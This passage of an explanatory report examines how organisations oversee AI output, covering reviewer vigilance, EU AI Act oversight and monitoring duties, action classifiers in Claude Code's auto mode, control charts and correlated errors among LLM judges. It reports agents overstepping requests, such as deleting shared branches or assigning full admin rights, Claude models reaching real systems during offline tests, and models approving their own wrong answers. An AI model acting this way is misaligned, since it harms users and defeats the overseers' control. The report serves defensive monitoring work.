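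Chen and Howe had less success with planted targets in a simulation of breast screening. In one arrangement, two people examined every image and a third resolved disagreements, as in a screening programme in Victoria, Australia. In the other, one person examined each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add images with a known target, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, the planted targets led people to find more real targets but also to raise more false alarms. People distinguished images with a target from those without about equally well in both arrangements, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

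The two results are compatible, because Becker and colleagues compared planted targets with a single unaided searcher and Chen and Howe compared them with a pair. Neither study used text. Even a shift towards more suspicion could benefit the insurer, since a false alarm takes a handler a few minutes to check and a wrongly refused claim can cost a customer thousands of dollars. However, making errors seem common takes many planted ones. Raising the share of wrong letters from 2% to 10% would take about 89 planted letters for every 1,000 real ones, and the insurer would have to make sure that none reached a customer.

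Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every case whether they were right makes them more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because the feedback keeps confirming that there was nothing to find. Giving feedback only on planted errors avoids this problem.

Forcing people to slow down has not helped much. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which rare targets were still harder to find when people had to wait before answering or were shown which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. A timer on the insurer's "approve" button would probably do little by itself.

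Changing the question worked better in one experiment. When researchers asked people only which item looked most like a target, instead of whether a target was present, the effect of rarity disappeared. It returned when they added a second question about whether the chosen item really was a target. The insurer could ask handlers to pick the statement in each letter that is most likely to be wrong and look it up. Handlers wouldn't have to decide that a letter was faulty before checking it, though the idea is untested on letters.

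A checklist likewise gives reviewers specific items to check. O'Kane and colleagues recommend one for dental notes that covers the tooth's identifier, left or right side, diagnosis, consent, medication and units. They also recommend logging the errors that reviewers miss, which would show what to add to the list.

AI can do much of the work of spotting errors for human reviewers. In the cancer-guideline study by Knauer and colleagues, people only had to verify the models' list of possible errors, which took minutes. An insurer's check could go further and show the letter's sentence about the appeal period beside the policy clause that sets it, so the handler could verify the number in seconds. If the check gave only a score, the handler would have to search the whole letter.

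Handlers who get used to highlighted sentences may stop reading the others, and would then miss any errors the model missed. If most flags are wrong, as GPT-5's were in the legal-citation test by Liu and colleagues, reviewers may also start to dismiss them. Knauer and colleagues did not compare reviewers with and without the models' help, so their study shows that people can verify an AI's flags quickly but does not show how well they read the rest of the text. One precaution is to have handlers record their own view of a claim before they see the model's, which would give them some of the advantage that the physicians in Seoul had.

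### Responsibility and the law

Critics of human oversight object that it often serves mainly to shift blame. When an employee has to approve a model's output before it reaches the customer, the employee can be blamed for any error that gets through, and the organisation can say that a person checked everything. O'Kane and colleagues warn that clinicians who keep responsibility for AI-written notes could become "liability sinks" for the technology. The evidence on detection strengthens the objection. If reviewers catch one dangerous command in seven, holding them responsible for the other six punishes them for errors that most people in their position would also have missed.

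A person can do things that no automated check can. A handler can phone the customer, recognise that a policy leads to an unfair result in an unusual case, or refuse to send a letter and explain why. Someone also has to be accountable for the decision, and a model cannot be. The dictation study shows that people can remove most errors when they have the time and a source to check against.

This is a good defence of review under those conditions, but not of approval steps that lack them. A handler with 90 seconds per letter and no policy to consult provides little protection, and whoever designed the job should be responsible for the errors that get through. Anthropic's policy reflects part of this distinction. It made the automated check the default for most individual and team users, but still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the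 systems that customers depend on.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

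Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and awareness of automation bias may not be enough to overcome it. The article also covers only high-risk uses. The Act's list of these includes areas such as hiring and credit scoring. In insurance, it includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so letters about flooded kitchens and damaged roofs would probably fall outside it. The EU has postponed the requirements, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

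## Monitoring the whole workflow

A handler who reads one letter can judge only that letter, but some errors show up only when someone compares the steps that led to an output or looks at hundreds of outputs together.

### Errors that no single output shows

Suppose the insurer gives the whole storm claim to an agent. The agent reads the adjuster's report, records the cause of the damage, finds the relevant clause, calculates the payment and drafts the letter. But it records the cause as groundwater instead of rain. Every later step is correct given that cause. Clause 6.3 excludes groundwater damage, so the agent leaves the carpet out of the payment, and the letter explains the decision accurately. A check that compares the letter with the recorded cause will pass it. To find the error, someone has to compare the recorded cause with the adjuster's report.

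An agent can also correctly carry out an action that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. Another user asked it to cancel a job, and it tried to delete the one with the closest matching name, which could have belonged to someone else. Checking the command alone could not have revealed the fault in either case, because the same command would have been fine if the user had asked for it.

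Other errors appear only in the totals. If the model starts giving eight wrong appeal periods a day instead of four, each one still looks like an isolated mistake to the handler who corrects it, especially if several handlers share the work.

### What to record

To find errors like these, the insurer needs a record of each claim from the first instruction to the final result:

| Record | In the storm claim | What it helps to find |
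|---|---|---|
| Request | The handler's instruction to the agent | Misread instructions and actions beyond the request |
| Retrieved material | The adjuster's report and the policy, with its version | Outdated, missing or wrong documents |
| Output | The letter and every intermediate result, such as the cause of the damage | The first step at which something false appears |
| Tool calls | Each search, calculation and change to the claim file | Steps that the agent skipped, repeated or added |
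| Edits | What the handler changed, and how long the review took | Recurring faults and hurried reviews |
| Outcome | Payments, complaints and appeals | Errors that got through every check |

Each entry needs a time and a claim number, so an investigator can put the steps in order. It also needs the versions of the model, prompt and checks. If the insurer overwrites the old policy whenever the wording changes, it may never find out which version the agent read.

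How much an organization can learn from its records depends on where people take part in the work. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, describe what hospitals can learn under different arrangements. When clinicians review every draft, the hospital can study their edits, rejections and review times. When a system acts first and staff review some cases later, the hospital needs to know whether the system refers the right cases for review and whether staff find errors in time to correct them. When the system handles routine cases by itself, the hospital should also measure how much follow-up work it leaves for staff and what happens to the patients.

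The findings should lead to changes. Poursoltan and colleagues suggest rewriting the prompt, changing the rules for referring cases to a person, auditing more often, narrowing the system's tasks or suspending it. If an insurer found wrong appeal periods mostly in letters about flood claims, it could send those letters to a handler until it had fixed the cause.

### Locating the faulty step

An agent's record of one task can run to hundreds of steps, and people often notice a failure at a later step than the one that caused it. Researchers usually look for the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. In the storm claim, that step is the entry for the cause of the damage. If the insurer changes "groundwater" to "rain" and reruns the remaining steps, the agent should pay for the carpet. Correcting only the letter would leave the wrong cause in the claim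 file, where it could affect the next decision.

Language models can search these records, but early results were poor. In 2025 researchers released Who&When, a benchmark of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the decisive step was right 14.2%. Leading models have improved a great deal since, so these figures probably understate what they can do now.

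On an easier task, finding the first wrong step in a mathematics solution, Claude Opus 5.5 more recently agreed with Theron on 28 of 30 attempts. However, it had reference solutions, which an insurer investigating a disputed claim does not have. A model's diagnosis is therefore best treated as a lead, which the insurer can test by correcting the suspected step and rerunning the task. This may take several reruns, because an agent can succeed or fail by chance.

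### Checking actions before they run

Finding the faulty step afterwards doesn't help if the agent has already deleted something irreplaceable. Claude Code's auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic compared with human approval, therefore assesses risky actions before the agent carries them out.

Most actions don't go to the classifier, which here is a language model that decides whether to allow or block each action it receives. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files within the project because the user can review those changes later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier, which works in two stages. It first gives an immediate yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it reasons through the same information before giving a final answer.

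Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, and on 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how rare overreaching actions are. If an agent takes 10,000 acceptable actions and 10 overreaching ones, the first stage alone would block about 850 acceptable actions and catch nine of the overreaching ones. Both stages together would block about 40 and catch eight. The second stage seems worth adding for ordinary programming, since people who are constantly interrupted tend to switch the checks off. It would be a poor choice if a single missed action could destroy a company's customer records.

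The 17% also comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work, so the current rates may be different.

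In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), an independent test of Claude Code and other coding agents, found that miss rates were far higher for actions the user had not authorised, and that explicitly stating the limits of the authorisation reduced these rates sharply.

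The classifier's accuracy also depends on what it is shown. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. When Anthropic included those, the classifier became worse at detecting overreach, perhaps because the agent's explanations influenced its decisions. However, without them the classifier can't distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it made up. Another version, given only the actions, missed the fewest overreaching ones but also blocked things that users had plainly requested. An insurer's check on "close the claim" would likewise need to include the handler's instruction.

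When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. A false alarm therefore normally leads to one more attempt and doesn't end the task. Claude Code returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, have included at least one block since mid-May 2026. One Gusto engineer still checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure.

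In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the command because the role went far beyond the request, which a check of the command's format would have missed.

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions also favours auto mode but is hard to interpret. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The grading model scored each session's severity from 0 to 10, and "serious" meant at least 7, the level of deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The gap held at every level of severity. All the sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

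These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 260 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, both percentages would work out to about six seriously harmful sessions. Anthropic does not report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode, so we can't tell from this comparison how much harm auto mode prevents. The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because the researchers could count every dangerous command.

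### Watching for change over time

An action check examines one step at a time. To find a slow rise in errors, an organisation must compare today's results with results from earlier days or weeks. Factories have done this since the 1920s with control charts, which the American physicist Walter Shewhart devised to distinguish real changes in production from chance variation. A control chart plots a measure over time and sets limits that the measure should rarely cross by chance alone.

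The insurer's check flags an average of 276 letters out of 10,000 a day, or 2.76%. If each letter has the same independent chance of a flag, the standard deviation is:

√(10,000 × 0.0276 × 0.9724) ≈ 16.4 letters

The usual limits lie three standard deviations above and below the average:

276 ± 3 × 16.4 ≈ 227 and 325

The insurer should investigate any day with more than 325 flags or fewer than 227. If nothing has changed, chance will cause such an alarm about once a year. A sharp fall matters too, because the check may have stopped working or the application may no longer be sending it every letter.

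The chart is good at detecting large changes. If the model's error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the average would rise to 352 flags, and most days would trigger an alarm. If the error rate rose only to 3%, the average would be 314 flags, and about one day in four would trigger an alarm.

It would hardly show a rise in wrong appeal periods from four to eight a day, because even if the check flagged every one, the total would only go from 276 to 280. The insurer therefore needs a separate chart for each important type of error. For a rare error, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average. If handlers normally confirm four wrong appeal periods a day, the standard deviation is 2 and the upper limit is 4 + 3 × 2 = 10. An increase to eight a day would take five or six days, on average, to produce a count above 10. An increase to six would take more than three weeks.

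A cumulative sum chart finds small, lasting increases sooner. Each day, the insurer subtracts five from the number of wrong appeal periods and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative. It investigates if the total exceeds 10. While the average is four a day, the total keeps falling back to zero. If the average rises to six, the total climbs by about one a day and passes 10 after roughly ten days. With these settings, the chart causes no more false alarms than the ordinary chart.

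Errors in real letters cluster more than these calculations assume. A storm can bring thousands of similar claims, and one misread clause could then produce dozens of wrong letters in a day. If past counts vary more than the formula predicts, the insurer should calculate its limits from those counts instead. Adding charts also increases the number of false alarms. With 20 charts that each give one false alarm a year, the insurer would have to investigate one about every 18 days.

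No chart of flags can reveal errors that the checks never flag, so the insurer still needs its audit sample.

#### Changes in the inputs

An error rate can rise even if nobody has changed the model. Suppose the insurer's model gets 1% of simple claims and 6% of complex ones wrong. If 80% of claims are simple, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. After a severe storm, half of the claims might be complex, which would raise the rate to 3.5%. Engineers call this kind of change drift. The insurer can track the types of claim, the length of the documents and how often the application fails to find the right policy, which often reveals drift before anyone finds an error.

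Monitoring can also make a system that is working well appear to be deteriorating. Poursoltan and colleagues give the example of a hospital model that identifies patients at high risk. If staff respond to its warnings and prevent the harm, fewer of its predictions come true, and the model looks less accurate. Changes in the patients or in how staff use the system can have similar effects. Retraining would be the wrong response in any of these cases. To separate the causes, Poursoltan and colleagues recommend introducing the system for randomly chosen groups where feasible, and otherwise comparing places that adopt it at different times.

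The insurer can test a new model silently by giving it real claims and recording its drafts without showing them to handlers or customers. Comparing these drafts with the letters the insurer sent would show whether the new model makes different mistakes. A silent test can't show how handlers will respond to the drafts.

#### Edits and complaints

The edits handlers already make during review are an early signal of problems and take little extra work to collect. If handlers start changing more appeal periods, something has probably gone wrong with the model or the documents it receives.

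A fall in edits is harder to interpret. As Poursoltan and colleagues point out, it can mean that the drafts have improved or that reviewers have stopped examining them closely. Review times can help distinguish the two. If handlers edit half as many letters and spend half as long on each, the insurer should not assume that the model has become more accurate. Edits can also be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which a model and human staff extracted data on the quality of hospital care. The humans were at fault in nearly half of the cases where they disagreed with the model. The insurer therefore needs someone to check a sample of the edits and decide whether the handler or the model was right.

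Complaints can reveal errors that passed every check, but they arrive late and underrepresent errors in customers' favor. The customer with the flooded kitchen, whose letter wrongly gave her 60 days to appeal, has no reason to complain until the insurer rejects an appeal she makes on day 45. A customer who receives too much money may never complain. The insurer would learn more if it sorted complaints by type of error and linked each one to its claim record. A few complaints about appeal periods would then prompt a search for other letters with the same error.

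### A fault found months late

Records help only if someone examines them in time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real computer systems of three organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident involving its own models. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything.

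The evidence had therefore been in Anthropic's records for up to three months, and it took about a day to find. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs as the tests ran, or reviewing them more thoroughly afterwards, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The first review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth incident, from January. The review relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that had also had internet access, including the one where the incident occurred. Anthropic found these tests in August, about seven months after the incident, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

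In September, Anthropic reported that it had widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records (about 2%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four again is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of such a large search.

An ordinary fault can last just as long if nobody looks for it. A fault that put the wrong appeal period in four extra letters a day would produce about 850 wrong letters if it went unnoticed for seven months.

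### The duty to monitor under EU law

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. Under the current text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*), the provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. It must use the data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The data can come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources. Where relevant, the analysis must also cover how the system interacts with other AI systems.

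The provider also needs a written monitoring plan as part of the system's technical documentation. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, but the article sets no minimum detection rate or sample size. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance on these plans, including a template.

Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, though it may have little practical effect yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives that day as the Act's general date of application. The amendments in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but not Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products.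 But a provider can hardly monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, so the duty will probably begin to matter when they do, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

Article 72 would probably not cover the insurer's claims letters, but it would apply if the insurer built its own system for pricing life insurance. The insurer could then add the required monitoring to the procedures it already follows under financial services law, provided those procedures gave equivalent protection.

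## When different checks miss the same errors

Suppose the insurer runs two automated checks on every letter, and each misses 20% of the wrong ones. The errors that one check misses are usually harder than the rest for the other to catch, so more wrong letters will probably get past both checks than multiplying the miss rates predicts. That calculation gives 4%, or 8 of the day's 200 wrong letters, and is right only if each check catches the errors the other misses as often as it catches the rest.

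The correlation between the checks' misses, ρ, measures this overlap. For each check, score every wrong letter 1 if the check misses it and 0 if the check catches it. The covariance of the two sets of scores is the share of errors that both checks miss, minus the product of their miss rates, m₁ and m₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(m₁(1 − m₁)) and √(m₂(1 − m₂)), gives ρ. Rearranging gives the share that both miss:

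share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If each check misses 20% of errors and ρ is 0.3, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.088, so about 18 wrong letters get past both checks instead of the 8 expected if the misses were independent.

| Correlation (ρ) | Errors missed by both | Out of 200 wrong letters | Share of one check's misses that the other also misses |
|---|---|---|---|
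| 0 | 4% | 8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 11 | 28% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 18 | 44% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 27 | 68% |
| 1 | 20% | 40 | 100% |

The last column matters most to an insurer that already has one check and is considering a second. The second check catches 80% of all errors, but at a correlation of 0.3 it catches only 56% of the errors the first one misses.

The share of errors that two checks both miss can't exceed the smaller of their miss rates. If one check misses 10% of errors and the other misses 5%, both miss 0.5% when their misses are independent, and 5% when the first check misses everything the second one does. The separate miss rates don't show how many errors both checks actually miss. When the miss rates differ, the correlation between the checks' misses, ρ, can't reach 1. Its maximum in this example is about 0.69, so a ρ of 0.6 would mean nearly complete overlap.

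Checks can be correlated without influencing each other, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 40 of the 200 wrong letters contain a hard error, such as a misapplied clause, and 160 contain an easy one. Each check misses 64% of the hard errors and 9% of the easy ones, or 20% overall, and within each group the checks are independent. About 16 of the hard errors and one or two of the easy ones will then get past both checks, again about 18 in total.

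### Programs written independently

Software engineers met this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. Its promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

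Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After every program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

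About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and programs from the two universities had faults in common. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points. If the points are in line, that angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer allowed for only one of these cases.

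Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may remove mostly the slips unique to one programmer and leave the common misconceptions. If something similar happens with language models, training and simple rules will remove the easy errors, and the remaining errors will be the ones that further checks are most likely to all miss.

The experiment covered one small program. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the technique disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

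Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used the original specification, models from several developers and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made errors on the same two conditions, which check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many, from different agents and in different languages, made the mistake of calculating the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

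Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs. Single programs failed an average of 387 times, and groups of three failed 131 times. However, more than half of the single-program average came from one very poor program with 10,469 failures, which two better programs could outvote. Voting helped much less with shared faults. Nearly a third of the groups still failed some tests because two of their members were wrong on the same test.

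### Shared errors between language models

Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they may share misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

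Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An LLM judge that has to work out the answer for itself will mark a wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake as the model it is checking. In tests by Kim and colleagues, judges consistently overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

The 60% is how often two models chose the same option on questions they both got wrong, so it is not a value of ρ. Some of the agreement may arise because certain wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key may also contribute, since two models that both answer correctly will then appear to share an error.

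Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured both terms of the joint-miss formula. They gave true and false claims to 15 openly available models from five families, including Llama and Qwen. The researchers used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim.

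Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The correlation had so little effect because about half of the shared acceptance came from the other term, m₁m₂, which depends only on the models' accuracy. The insurer would face the same trade-off. If two checks each miss 20% of the errors, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the number of wrong letters that get past both from about 20 to 16. If the check from the other family misses 25% instead, 19 get past, and most of the benefit is lost. A check from the same family that misses only 10% would let about 13 through, even with ρ still at 0.36.

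Shared acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, a much larger gap than the one between same-family and cross-family pairs. Gorbett and colleagues therefore recommend measuring overlap on data like the deployment's instead of inferring it from who made the models. Their models judged short claims without reasoning first, so the exact percentages may not apply to a judge that reasons about a whole letter before judging it.

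Adding more judges brings diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test used 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labelled, and the majority label counted as right. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges, out of k, that would provide the same information:

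effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

No matter how many similar judges an organisation adds, the effective number can't exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the best single judge's 71.8%. Ambiguous items explain only part of this. On items where at least 80% of the people had agreed, the effective number of judges was still only 2.7.

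With three or more checks, the correlations between pairs don't determine how many errors get past every check, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of the insurer's 200 wrong letters, and no two checks are correlated. Each pair then misses eight letters together. If every pair misses the same eight, those letters get past all three checks, but if each pair misses a different eight, none do. The insurer can find out how many get through only by counting the errors that all three checks miss.

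The same paper reports such a count for language models. All 17 models tested on a set of open-ended mathematics problems got the same 5.2% of them wrong. For each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. The science questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but the contrast suggests that the overlap in errors on one task is a poor predictor of the overlap on another.

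### When a model checks its own answers

An organisation might use one model both to write its letters and to check them. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of self-checking in six small, openly available models that can interpret images. Each model answered questions about medical images, then judged in a fresh session whether its answers were right. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

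To check whether the models simply accepted almost any answer, the researchers had each one judge wrong answers from all six models, without telling it which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had produced it. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70–90% of its own.

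The models repeated the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases even when they answered again without seeing their earlier answer. Most of the overlap therefore seems to come from misreading the image in the same way twice, rather than from the influence of the earlier answer.

The researchers got better results with a narrower question. They had the model identify the smallest visible difference between its answer and an alternative, then had a fresh session look for that feature without seeing either answer. The result decided whether the original answer stood. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had previously accepted, but also rejected 12.1% of the right ones. Similarly, the insurer could ask a judge how many days the policy allows for an appeal, without showing it the letter, and have code compare the reply with the letter's figure.

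The figure would probably be lower than 71.0% for other kinds of work. Five of the models accepted far fewer wrong answers about everyday images than about medical ones, and a leading model might do better on both.

### A minimum for shared errors, without an answer key

Measuring how many errors two checks share normally requires knowing which outputs are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to establish a minimum without knowing this. They use pairs of opposite statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Each model judges the two statements separately. If two models both accept both statements, they must have made the same error, whichever statement is false.

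Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In six of the 10, both models also accept the true statement. Accepting both statements in a pair is always an error, so we can count these six without an answer key and conclude that the models share errors on at least 6% of the pairs. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. That model's verdict is consistent and looks like a correct answer, so the count misses these four. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the models' verdicts alone cannot guarantee a higher minimum.

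The bound is least informative for the most consistent models, because it is zero for two models that never contradict themselves, however many errors they share. When the researchers used the models' written answers and corrected for their tendency to say yes, the method revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors.

The insurer could try this with two LLM judges by asking whether the appeal period in a letter matches the policy and, separately, whether it differs from the policy. It would have to choose statements that are true opposites. "The policy allows 60 days" and "the policy allows 30 days" are not, because the policy might allow 45.

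### When a second reviewer helps

Studies that pool several reviewers' findings are more encouraging. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others, then gave the papers to models from three developers and to two commercial review tools. The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which leave a reviewer no sentence to check. Running the same model again found nothing new, so the gain came from using different systems.

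Even so, the systems' misses were strongly correlated. If the eleven systems Litvak lists had missed errors independently, each error would have had about a 1 in 6,500 chance of getting past all of them, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100 errors.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many must have been duplicates or described real faults already in the papers before Litvak planted others, but an author who pooled the reviews would have to sort through them all.

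Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared two reviews by the same model with one review by each of two models. The reviews covered 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 64 errors (42.7%). One review by Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%).

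GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, which probably explains part of the difference. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found about 52% of the errors, not significantly fewer than the mixed pair. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of using a different model from that of using a stronger one.

The way Song counted errors may also have favoured GPT-5.4. A program matched the reviewers' comments with the planted errors, partly by looking for Korean keywords. Of the 30 Claude reviews used in the mixed pair, 20 were in English, so the program may not have counted some of the errors they found. Song also could not check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's original output.

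The mixed pair still shared more misses than expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their reviews were independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They both missed 65, which gives a ρ of about 0.31. The example of the insurer's two checks with a correlation of 0.3 is therefore realistic. Together, those checks let through 18 wrong letters, more than twice as many as independent checks would, but less than half of the 40 that either would let through alone.

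The results also differ because the researchers combined the reviews differently. Litvak and Song counted an error as found if any reviewer found it. Kohli's judges voted, so eight judges with the same misconception could outvote the one that was right. Accepting a flag from any reviewer keeps every error they find, but also every false alarm. If the insurer's two checks each flag 2% of the correct letters, and these false alarms are independent, this rule flags 388 correct letters a day, compared with 196 for one check. Requiring both checks to agree would reduce this to about four. But at a ρ of 0.3, it would miss 62 of the 200 wrong letters, more than either check alone.

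The type of task may matter too. Kohli's judges all answered the same short question, so they could fail only by misjudging it. A reviewer of a long paper can also miss an error by concentrating on other parts of the text. If each model tends to concentrate on different things, adding another model would find errors that rerunning the first would not, as happened in Litvak's test.

### Which differences matter most

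Checks can differ in the information they use, their method, the model that runs them, or whether a person does the work. No study has compared all four, but the evidence suggests that using different information and methods reduces shared misses more than using a different model.

Checks that use the same information can all miss the same errors. If 20 of the insurer's 200 wrong letters rely on last year's policy, adding more judges that read the same policy won't help, but a lookup in the current policy database could catch all 20. Similarly, in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, the reviewing system that always fetched the cited paper found far more citation errors in astrophysics than the other systems did.

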